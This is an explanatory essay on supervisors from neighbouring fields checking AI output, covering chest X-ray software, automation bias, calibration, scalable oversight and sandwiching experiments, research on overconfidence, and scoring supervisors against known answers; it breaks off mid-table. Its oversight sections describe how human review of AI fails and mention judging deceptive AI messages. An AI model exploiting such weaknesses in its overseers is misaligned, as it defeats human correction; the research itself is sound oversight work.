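# Checking AI work from a neighbouring field: supervisors who are expert close by but new to the task

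## Who the adjacent expert is and why such people end up checking AI

People who approve the work of an AI system often come from a field close to the task but have not practised the task itself. For example, a patient arrives in an emergency department short of breath, the staff take a chest X-ray, and AI software identifies pneumonia in the lower right lung. The emergency physician must accept, reject or correct that reading, and then treat the patient. Emergency physicians see plenty of chest X-rays, but they have much less training in interpreting them than radiologists, who do this daily.

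Chest X-rays are the most common radiological examination in the world. More than 190 AI radiology products have a European CE mark, according to *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). Gaube and colleagues note that as long as such software does not diagnose autonomously, its output is advice and a physician makes the final decision. According to the overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, AI models have reached expert level at reading chest X-rays, so the advice may be better than the physician's own reading.

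The physician in this case is the supervisor, the person who must accept, reject or correct AI output. A radiologist would be a task expert, someone with training and practice in the task the AI has done. The emergency physician is an adjacent expert, someone with strong expertise in a neighbouring field or specialty but little practice in the task itself. A hospital accountant looking at the same screen would be a novice, someone with no relevant training in the task or in a neighbouring field. "Little practice" is a matter of degree, and some emergency physicians read X-rays well. Gaube and colleagues draw the line by discipline, counting radiologists as task experts and internal and emergency physicians as "non-task experts".

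These labels describe a person in relation to a task. If the software then proposed a treatment for the pneumonia and the radiologist had to approve it, the radiologist would be the adjacent expert and the emergency physician would be the task expert.

### Three kinds of adjacency

Adjacent experts differ in the knowledge they bring. Some share a profession with the task expert but work in another specialty. The emergency physician knows the anatomy, the diseases and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, and has also examined the patient, which the radiologist may not have done. The main thing the physician lacks is training in reading images. Such knowledge can be precise within its own field. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can confidently rule out heart disease but cannot say what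 the patient does have.

Other adjacent experts know the tools but not the subject. An economist checking an AI's statistical analysis of hospital infection rates can tell whether the regression is sound, but may not know that two of the hospitals count infections differently. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) describe the same limit in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on AI in research. They write that a senior researcher may readily assess output that uses a familiar method and still lack the knowledge to evaluate a claim from another field, because the assumptions that matter become harder to recognise. They also argue, though they did not measure this, that checking the same claim can take an expert a few minutes and a novice several days, while someone trained in a different field may be unable to judge it at all. Their novice seems to be a beginner inside the field, such as a doctoral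 student, who at least knows what to read next, which would explain why they place the outsider below the novice.

A third sort of adjacent expert can judge finished work but can't produce it. For example, a product designer knows what an app should do but cannot write the code. A reader commenting on a 2021 essay about supervising AI gave a much older example, a business owner who knows what a deal should achieve and relies on a lawyer's knowledge of the law to draw up the contract. The reader guessed that an owner who also knew contract law would usually get a much better contract.

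Whether this kind of judgement is enough depends on the check available. Anyone who can do arithmetic can test a claimed solution to an equation by putting the number back in, but validating a long mathematical proof requires following the argument. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, makes the general point that verification takes little competence where a quick check exists, and close to full competence on ill-structured or research-level problems, which are also the problems where AI is most useful. A designer can click through an app to see whether the buttons work, but clicking will not reveal that it stores passwords insecurely.

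### Why the job falls to people outside the task

One reason adjacent experts end up checking AI is that current systems cover so many fields. The chest X-ray product does a single job, so its makers can specify who should supervise it. A general-purpose language model answers questions about drug interactions, tax and contract law with the same confidence, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that users without domain-specific checking procedures have little way to tell whether the advice is valid. A paper on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), describes how this changes human review. A narrow tool produces a score or a category and its accuracy on the task is known, so the officer only has to decide whether the result makes sense in the wider situation. A general-purpose system takes over the analysis, so reviewing it properly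 requires the time and expertise that the police force had hoped to save by adopting it.

Meanwhile, Yin and colleagues argue that human experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, for example in cardiology, oncology or the analysis of one sector of the stock market. A task that crosses several of these fields may have no task expert. Each person qualified to check the output is then an adjacent expert for part of it.

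Where task experts do exist, there are rarely enough of them. Mathematics had an extreme case in 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, mathematicians were still studying the manuscript when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems. Celik and Al-Hashimi, who recount this, note that the results were at different stages of verification and that the company or others later revised or withdrew some entries. Formal proof checkers, which have no equivalent in most professions, do much of the checking in mathematics, though a person still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians meant.

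The supervisor is usually whoever was using the system. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, stop to ask their user for permission, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the user an overseer. They argue that to oversee well, the user would have to assess each decision as a task expert would. The EU AI Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interpret, override and disregard their output. But Mitchell and colleagues think governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet these demands.

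### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that human-factors researchers first described it in aviation, and that others later documented it in software that advises doctors. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong guidance. The emergency physician would make an error of omission by not looking for a collapsed lung because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission by giving antibiotics for a pneumonia that the software wrongly reported.

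The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so people may check better AI less well.

Some wrong approvals come from a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias. An emergency physician may study the image, weigh it against the software's reading, and still miss a fault that only a radiologist would see. An experiment that only counts approvals cannot distinguish this physician from one who barely looked. This matters because urging people to take more care can help those who are inattentive but does very little for those who lack the knowledge.

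The opposite failure is to reject good advice. A supervisor who rejected everything would catch every error but would also lose all the correct work. Researchers call this failure algorithm aversion. Gaube and colleagues use the term for a preference for human advice over an algorithm's, while Kahn and colleagues use it for rejecting an algorithm's recommendation in favour of one's own judgement, which is the sense that matters for a supervisor. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

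To avoid these failures, supervisors need to know roughly where their own knowledge stops. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A physician who is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses is well calibrated if about eighty of them are correct. Clinical researchers also speak of "trust calibration", which *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support in hospitals, defines as the match between a clinician's confidence in the system and the system's reliability. A physician can have one kind of calibration without the other, for example by knowing that the software is right nine times in ten but having no idea whether the reading on the screen is wrong.

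### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

AI safety researchers study a more general form of the emergency physician's problem. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that aim to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge reliably alone. The oversight is called scalable because it should remain reliable even after models reach broadly human-level performance, a goal Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Proposals include AI critics that point out flaws in another model's work, and debates in which two sides argue before a human judge. Interest has grown as AI outputs have become longer and more complex. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that the human who evaluates these outputs is "fast becoming the weak link".

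Such methods are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the task, nobody can say whether the method worked. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way round this in the 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task at which the model is sandwiched between two groups of people, more capable than one and less capable than the other. The less capable group supervises the model using the method being tested. The more capable group gives no help and only scores the result at the end. If the less capable group gets close to the judgements the experts would have made, that is some evidence that the method would work where no experts exist. Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design and tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts.

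The word "non-expert" is a problem for anyone interested in adjacent experts because it covers both them and novices. Two of Cotra's examples involve novices or something close: people who cannot code supervise a coding model, and people who know very little economics or physics supervise a model that answers questions about it. In another, people fluent in either English or French, with barely any grasp of the other language, supervise a translation model. These supervisors have a specific kind of partial expertise. Someone fluent in English can tell at once whether an English translation reads well, but not whether it is faithful to the French.

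Later work has kept the category loose. Bowman and colleagues describe non-experts as people who lack "some crucial skills or knowledge", which fits both the emergency physician and the accountant. They screened participants by score, not background, and left out of their results one participant on each task who did too well unaided. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) had users guide a model towards a requirements document for a website. It defines the non-expert as someone who lacks either software expertise or time and attention, which would include a senior engineer in a hurry. In most of its tests, a language model stood in for the non-expert. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on questions that ranged from facts to deceptive AI behaviour. They recruited the raters from an online pool of people who do AI-related tasks,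 not by field.

This is reasonable, since the researchers wanted to know whether help works for people who need it. But a method that helps novices may add nothing for an adjacent expert who already knows what it supplies. It could also do harm if the expert takes the help as confirmation of a half-informed hunch.

### Two expectations

One plausible view is that partial knowledge gives adjacent experts partial protection against AI errors. An emergency physician can notice when an AI's reading of a scan contradicts the patient's symptoms, while an accountant can't, so the physician should catch more errors than the accountant but fewer than a radiologist. Some evidence supports this view. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 demographically similar members of the public in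 nine countries. The cadets, who have general military training and some instruction in AI, calibrated their trust in the algorithm better. The study included no practised target analysts, so it doesn't show how far short of task experts the cadets fell, and it doesn't establish that their training made the difference.

The rival view is that partial knowledge makes reviewers more confident without helping them catch errors. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that experts tend to rely on AI advice too little and novices too much, mainly because of how competent they feel. Adjacent experts could easily feel competent just because they know the vocabulary and are used to being right at work. AI errors also tend to be plausible, so a reviewer from a neighbouring field can miss them on a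 quick look. On this view, the physician would approve as many wrong readings as the accountant, but more confidently, and might also reject some correct ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues more broadly that when the AI is stronger than the human reviewer, unstructured review makes results worse and creates false assurance.

Mitchell and colleagues write that experts over-rely on AI especially "in contexts slightly outside their expertise". Their example is an experienced developer who uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. It comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 developers. One had shipped a feature in Go after knowing the language for about a month, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The same developer also said "I'm not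 a judge of Go", which sounds more like knowing the limits of the review and shipping anyway than like false confidence. The interviews cannot show whether the code contained errors that a Go specialist would have caught.

A study that could decide between the two views would have to give task experts, adjacent experts and novices the same AI outputs, some right and some wrong, and record how sure each person was. Few studies come close. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues compared radiologists with adjacent experts but showed them only correct advice, so it could not reveal who would have caught a mistake. Both views may also be right, but about different errors. An emergency physician could easily catch a reading that makes no clinical sense but miss one that fits the patient's symptoms and misreads a shadow on the film.

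## Working out what a supervisor's knowledge covers, and how far to trust their confidence

An adjacent expert's chance of catching an error depends on whether they already have the skill needed to catch it. Decades before anyone had to approve AI output, psychologists were studying which skills people carry from one field to another. They usually gave the same problem to specialists, experts from elsewhere in the discipline, and beginners, then compared their approaches. None of the participants were checking a machine's work, so the experiments bear on AI supervision only indirectly.

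### What carries over from a neighbouring field

Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, recruited four professors who studied memory (the task experts), six professors of social or developmental psychology who had done little or no memory research (the adjacent experts), and 30 undergraduates (the novices). Schunn and Anderson's own label for the adjacent experts is "task-experts". The two groups of professors had published similar numbers of journal articles, 41 and 36 on average, but the memory researchers had published an average of 20 items on memory and the other professors 1.5.

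Participants had 40 minutes to decide which of two theories explained the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their practice. Nobody knew the cause at the time, so the memory researchers could not recall the answer. The first theory was that people link a memory to the surroundings in which they formed it, and spaced practice takes in more varied surroundings. The second was that the mind sets the rate of forgetting by how far apart an item's earlier appearances were. Participants designed experiments on a computer by choosing settings for six variables, such as the time between study sessions and the kind of memory test. They predicted each result, and the program then showed them simulated data from a mathematical model of memory.

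The adjacent experts matched the task experts on general experimental skills. All ten professors referred to the theories while designing their experiments, compared with 64% of the undergraduates with higher maths scores and 6% of the rest. The professors never broke basic rules of design, for example by comparing two settings too close together to show a difference, whereas the undergraduates broke such rules about a third of the time. About a third of the undergraduates, but none of the professors, defended a conclusion about at least one theory from opinion, without mentioning their results.

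On skills specific to memory research, the adjacent experts did no better than the undergraduates. The memory researchers always chose delays in the range where one of the theories made its most telling predictions, but the other groups often didn't. The memory researchers were also more likely to vary the kind of memory test, because they knew that many results found with one kind of test disappear with another. All four memory researchers worked out that the first theory was wrong, but far fewer people in the other groups did.

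Schunn and Anderson explain the pattern by writing each skill as an if-then rule. A rule carries over to a new field if it uses only information that anyone has, and it fails if it depends on a fact from the field. Avoiding extreme results takes both general and field-specific knowledge. Every experimenter knows that scores bunched near 0% or 100% reveal little, but choosing settings that prevent this requires some idea of how fast people forget. An adjacent expert may therefore know the right question to ask about a piece of AI output but be unable to judge the answer.

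The groups had only four and six people, so the failure to find a difference between the professors is weak evidence that they were equally good. Schunn and Anderson also chose a jargon-free problem that even undergraduates could understand, which probably made the adjacent experts look more capable than they would on most professional tasks.

Two earlier experiments, which Schunn and Anderson summarise, had similar results. In 1983 Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked four groups how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. Chemists did no better than undergraduates, so a general scientific training was apparently not close enough to help. In 1993 Schraagen asked psychologists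 to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists in sensory psychology, but specialists rated their designs much lower. The designs were logical but unlikely to work, for practical reasons that an outsider would not know.

This result is worrying for AI supervision, because a person who produces a logical but unworkable design would presumably approve one too. But all three experiments tested how well people produced work, and recognising a flaw can be easier than avoiding it, so the results may understate how well the same people would check work.

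### When knowledge from one field misleads in another

An adjacent expert can do worse than fall back to the level of a novice, because their knowledge sometimes pushes them towards a particular wrong answer. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, gave 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine four patient cases each and analysed their spoken reasoning. The specialists came up with more possible diagnoses inside their own field than outside it, and thought those diagnoses more probable. The researchers describe this as a tendency to "pull" cases towards one's specialty.

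The effect on a supervisor would depend on whether the AI's answer matched what the supervisor already expected. If software wrongly blamed a patient's breathlessness on heart failure, a cardiologist would already be inclined towards that diagnosis and would find the error more convincing than a colleague from another specialty would. If it correctly blamed a blood clot in the lung, the same cardiologist might be too quick to reject it. The cardiologist would then miss more wrong diagnoses of heart failure and reject more correct diagnoses of other conditions, and a single average score would hide both effects. Hashem and colleagues did not include AI advice, so this effect on supervisors is not established.

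The pull may also be reasonable in the specialist's usual work. Most patients who reach a heart clinic have something wrong with their heart, so a cardiologist there can reasonably start from that assumption. The assumption becomes a bias when the cases come from somewhere else, as often happens when an organisation gives someone a stream of AI output to approve.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of the signs they were responding to, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A very good nurse from an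 adult ward who was asked to check an AI's infection alerts for newborns could therefore mistake those signs for evidence against infection, and be quite confident in that judgment.

### Skilled at some tasks and unable to tell which

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuitions work, such as fireground commanders who settle on a good plan without comparing alternatives. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that an intuitive judgement deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. They don't count the feeling of being right as a condition, and write that "subjective experience is not a reliable indicator of judgment accuracy".

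Kahneman had learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt he could read the next candidate just as well, which he called the illusion of validity.

The two conditions apply to tasks, not whole professions, so one person can meet them for some parts of a job but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. According to UC Irvine lecture slides on their argument, auditors, nurses and physicians appear on both of the psychologist James Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts judge well and one of professions whose experts judge badly. This makes sense if people in these professions have mastered some of their tasks and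 never had the chance to master others.

According to the slides, the two research traditions differ over whether professionals notice the limits of their expertise. Researchers in Klein's tradition describe experts as the people who recognise that a situation is anomalous, while those in Kahneman's think experts too often apply knowledge that serves one purpose to another. If Klein's side is right, an adjacent expert supervising an AI will often realise that an output is beyond them and ask for help, but if Kahneman's is right, they will approve it, and the record will show a confident approval by a qualified person.

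### Why confidence can run ahead of skill

Most people start out somewhat overconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team (2024) cites a review of several hundred calibration studies in which people's confidence often exceeded their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, as when they are 85% confident and 70% correct.

If a supervisor's confidence always exceeded their accuracy by 15 points, whoever relies on them could subtract 15. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* distinguishes metacognitive bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's correct decisions from one's incorrect ones. If a supervisor is 95% sure of the outputs they judge correctly and 80% sure of the ones they get wrong, their confidence is inflated but still shows which approvals to look at again. If they are 90% sure of both, subtracting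 points won't help identify the mistakes. A review passage in *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* reports that physicians' confidence in their diagnoses sometimes has little correlation with their accuracy, so even practising professionals can have poor metacognitive sensitivity.

Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) provides some of the best evidence on how inflated confidence develops. It reports six studies, four of them in the laboratory. In one task, participants learned to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that pointed to each disease only some of the time. At first they were slightly underconfident. They were right 55% of the time and believed they were right 50% of the time, according to Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*. After a few cases their confidence rose sharply,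 and their accuracy did not keep pace. Sanchez and Dunning call this the beginner's bubble and think it arose because participants formed elaborate, mistaken theories from a handful of cases and trusted them. Later cases contradicted the theories, so confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, and then it began to rise again. The other two studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy across the life course. Self-ratings surged among young adults, although actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily throughout adulthood.

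An adjacent expert who has just started checking AI output is a beginner at that task, so their first few weeks may be the riskiest. In the experiment, further cases eventually undermined people's theories, but supervisors often never find out which of their approvals were mistakes. Without that information, their overconfidence may not shrink at all. Unlike the participants, who knew nothing about zombie diseases, an adjacent expert arrives with theories from real work. Those theories could be better than a beginner's guesses, or they could just be harder to dislodge.

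In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked participants how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with a list of financial concepts, some of which did not exist. People who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim they knew the invented concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a second study, people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology specifically. Another experiment, recounted in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), used an easy geography quiz to make some participants feel knowledgeable. They were more likely than participants who had taken a hard quiz to say they recognised places that do not exist.

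Language models sometimes cite articles that don't exist, and an adjacent expert who thinks such a reference sounds familiar is making much the same mistake. The effect was limited to the subject people felt strong in, so the danger should be greatest where AI output uses the vocabulary of the supervisor's own field. A physician is probably more likely to accept an invented syndrome than an invented tax rule.

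The study that seems to fit adjacent experts best is about public knowledge of science. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (Lackner, Francisco, Mendonça and colleagues, 2023) used four large surveys spanning 30 years in Europe and the United States, and found that overconfidence was highest among people with middling knowledge.

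They measured confidence without asking anyone how confident they were. The surveys contained statements about science that respondents could call true or false, or answer with "don't know". Someone who gives a wrong answer in place of "don't know" presumably thought they knew. Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, an early version of the work, set out the reasoning with 84,469 interviews from 34 countries and 13 statements. Let k be the share of statements a person gets right, and c the share on which they venture an answer at all. A person who answers only when they know has c = k and makes no errors. For everyone else, the share of wrong answers is c − k. The curve that Francisco and colleagues fitted to the data is roughly

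c = 0.1 + 2k − k²

so the share of wrong answers is about 0.1 + k(1 − k), which is largest at k = 0.5. At that point a person gets half the statements right, about 35% wrong, and says "don't know" to only 15%. (The coefficients are rounded, so the formula overshoots slightly for people who know nearly everything.) Respondents who knew least stayed closest to the ideal, because they mostly admitted that they did not know. The 2023 paper turned this into a single score, the ratio of wrong answers to "don't know" answers.

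### How far these findings apply to professionals

The best-known result in this area is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. Critics have argued for years that part of it is an artefact. Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they did better than 65% of the others. The bottom quarter actually did better than about 12% on average, so they overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter did better than about 88%, so they underestimate themselves by more than 20. This produces the familiar graph even though skill has no effect on how people see themselves. Luck adds to the effect, because some of the people at the bottom had a bad day and were right to think they were usually better. The reference article *Dunning–Kruger effect* also describes a 2006 study of task difficulty, which found that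 the best and worst performers on moderately difficult tasks differed little in how well they predicted their standing.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the beginner's bubble. Sanchez and Dunning followed the same people over time and compared their confidence with their accuracy at each stage, so they did not have to sort people by score.

Lackner and colleagues' measure has a different weakness, which comes from guessing. In a group of people who know no science and differ only in how willing they are to guess, the boldest would guess on every true-or-false statement, score about 50%, and look half-informed and overconfident. The most cautious would answer "don't know" every time, score zero, and look ignorant but humble. At the other end of the scale, people who get nearly everything right have almost no room for wrong answers. Confidence could therefore appear to peak at middling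 knowledge even if knowledge had no effect on it. The team also ran a survey with two direct measures of confidence, and confidence again rose faster than knowledge, according to LIP's *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from the lead researcher's institute. This supports the general trend, but the exact position of the peak deserves less trust.

Other studies put the peak elsewhere. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light et al., 2022) found that the strongest opponents of scientific consensus knew the least and rated their own knowledge the highest. PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* reports a study in which the gap was widest among the lowest scorers, although the artefact can produce this kind of result.

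All of these surveys are correlational, and the LIP release says that the science study does not imply causation. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) comes closer to a causal test. According to the summary in Nebel's *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*, one group of participants diagnosed illnesses from descriptions of symptoms with no preparation. A second group first studied a sheet of common illnesses and their typical symptoms, and a third could look at the same sheet throughout. The third group did best. The second group did worst, below the people who had seen nothing, and was the most overconfident. Its members also felt less need for more information about the patient. A short look at correct information can apparently leave people worse off than none, at least when they have to work from memory afterwards.

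The biggest problem is applying quiz results to professions. A person with seven right answers out of 13 is about halfway up a science quiz, but an emergency physician can't be placed halfway between an accountant and a radiologist in the same way, because the physician knows some parts of the task extremely well and other parts hardly at all. One number for "intermediate knowledge" would average these together. The measure also might not generalise beyond scientific knowledge, or to surveys that penalise wrong answers heavily, according to the LIP release. Approving a treatment is closer to a survey with heavy penalties, and professionals may hold back more when a mistake has consequences.

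The professional evidence here doesn't show overconfidence peaking at intermediate levels of experience. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, a 2026 study, found overconfidence at every career stage, and medical students had the poorest match between confidence and accuracy. On ten cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, participants averaged 62.8% accuracy and 69.2% confidence. Only four participants (6%) got all ten right, and two of those were still in training. All the participants were in or entering the same specialty, so the study doesn't show how a physician from a neighbouring specialty would have done.

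The laboratory work and the medical studies both support the conclusion that a person's confidence in a judgement they have not practised is poor evidence that the judgement is right. No study here tested whether adjacent experts are more overconfident than novices, so we should not conclude that they are.

### Knowing the task and knowing about AI

Supervisors also vary in how much they know about AI, and organisations sometimes hope that training them in it will make up for what they don't know about the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, they gave an answer, received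 a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

They also scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had used it or written code. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. That chance rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% among people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more selective.

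The falling part of the curve is based on few people. The average background score was 0.23, the highest was 0.86, and only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly. In the fitted model, the score has a coefficient of 1.289 and its square a coefficient of −1.547, so the curve peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. That is more than one standard deviation above the average, so most respondents were on the rising side. The raw averages, without the model's adjustments, peak at a much lower score, around 0.2.

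Switching rates also don't show how well people judged the advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so a person who switches less will reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. One further result hints that some people could tell the two apart. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%. Skill at the task also affected switching. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

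The West Point experiment used the same task and did measure errors. Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets gave in to wrong advice less often than comparable members of the public (3.9% of these rounds, against 9.0%), but they rejected correct advice about as often (44.4%, against 45.1%). Both groups made far more mistakes by ignoring the AI than by trusting it.

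There is little evidence that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI, although their average background score was 0.41 against the public's 0.25. Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. After adjustment, the cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, and AI background did not predict who made the error. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, where guessing would give 50%, but practice scores did not predict the error in this analysis either. The source of the cadets' advantage is therefore unclear, and might be military training, motivation or the kind of person West Point admits. The public survey also dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, when people had seen a lot more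 of AI.

One difference between the cadets and the public does look like knowledge of how to use an adviser. The researchers described some advisers, both AI and human, as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for the tested ones (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished them. Testing status is a sensible guide to how much to rely on a system overall, but a supervisor has to know something about aircraft to tell which identifications are wrong.

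### Deciding which judgements a supervisor can make

These findings suggest a simple way to work out what a supervisor's approval is worth. Whoever assigns the job writes down the separate judgements that checking the output requires. For each one, they note whether the supervisor has made that judgement before and regularly found out if it was right. They then treat the supervisor's confidence on all the others as uninformative until someone has tested it. For an emergency physician who checks an AI's reading of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, the list might look like this:

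| Judgement | Has the physician made it before? | Did they find out if they were right? | Their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reading fit the patient's fever, cough and oxygen level? | Every day | Often, for patients who stay in the department; seldom for those sent home | Worth something, mostly for sicker patients |
| Is there really a shadow where the software marks one? | Often | Only if they go back and read the radiologist's report | Depends on that habit |
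| Is the shadow pneumonia, and not collapsed lung or a tumour? | Sometimes | Rarely, because the answer comes later and to another doctor | Uninformative until tested |
| Has the software missed something small elsewhere in the image? | Rarely | Almost never | Uninformative until tested |

The entries are examples and will differ from one hospital or physician to another. Two emergency physicians can have quite different lists if one has spent years reading the radiologists' reports the next morning.

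The third column matters most and is the easiest to fill in too generously. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions, and years in a job are not enough to meet them. Kahneman had plenty of practice at assessing officer candidates, but that did not make him an expert at it. The feedback should also come from cases like the ones the AI will produce. A nurse with 20 years of feedback on infections in adults should have a blank for infections in newborns, and probably a warning next to it, because some of the signs are reversed. A course on how AI systems work does not fill any of the blanks, although it may help the supervisor decide how much to rely on the system in general.

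When a supervisor makes a kind of judgement they haven't practised, their confidence is uninformative whether they approve or reject the output. The pull towards their own specialty could easily lead them to firmly reject correct work. The same caution applies to a developer who feels sure about a coding agent's work in an unfamiliar language, or to someone who judges a debate between two AI systems on a subject they have never studied. Doubt is different in practice, because a supervisor who says they don't know enough to judge can hand the case to someone else at little risk.

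None of the studies above tested this procedure on people who check AI output, so it is an inference from research on other tasks. It will also be wrong about some people. Schunn and Anderson's adjacent experts had done little or no memory research, and a strict reading of the list could have given them blanks for skills that carried over, so a blank should lead to a test rather than a ban. In the X-ray example, the test should focus on telling pneumonia from the things that resemble it and on spotting what the software has missed. A test using readings that clash with the patient's symptoms would mostly measure what the physician already does every day.

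## Testing a supervisor with outputs whose correctness is known

A tester can measure how well someone checks AI output by giving them outputs that task experts have already marked right or wrong and recording which ones they accept. For example, an emergency physician could review a few hundred AI readings of old chest X-rays for which the radiologists' conclusions are on file. The physician's score will depend on the scoring method the tester uses.

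### Why overall accuracy is a poor measure

Suppose the software reads 90% of the X-rays correctly. A physician who accepts every reading without opening the image also gets 90% right. A colleague who studies each image, fixes half of the software's errors and changes an equal number of correct readings to wrong ones gets 90% right too, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

Three measures distinguish the two supervisors. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the supervisor rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the supervisor rejects. The deference baseline is the accuracy of accepting every AI output unchecked, here 90%. The physician who never looked has a catch rate and a false rejection rate of zero, and a final score equal to the baseline. The colleague has a catch rate of at least 50% and a false rejection rate of about 6%.

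Experimenters often compare people who have AI help with people who don't, so it is easy to forget the baseline of accepting every AI output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When that was the AI, people would have done better by accepting all of its outputs.

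### Accuracy when the model is wrong

Shi and colleagues separate people's accuracy in this way on an unusually large scale, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, with three people answering each question in each of three conditions, one without AI help and two with different kinds of AI help. The most common of the three answers was taken as the human answer.

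The researchers also recorded whether an AI model got each question right on its own. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the model and people working without help, the questions divide like this:

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
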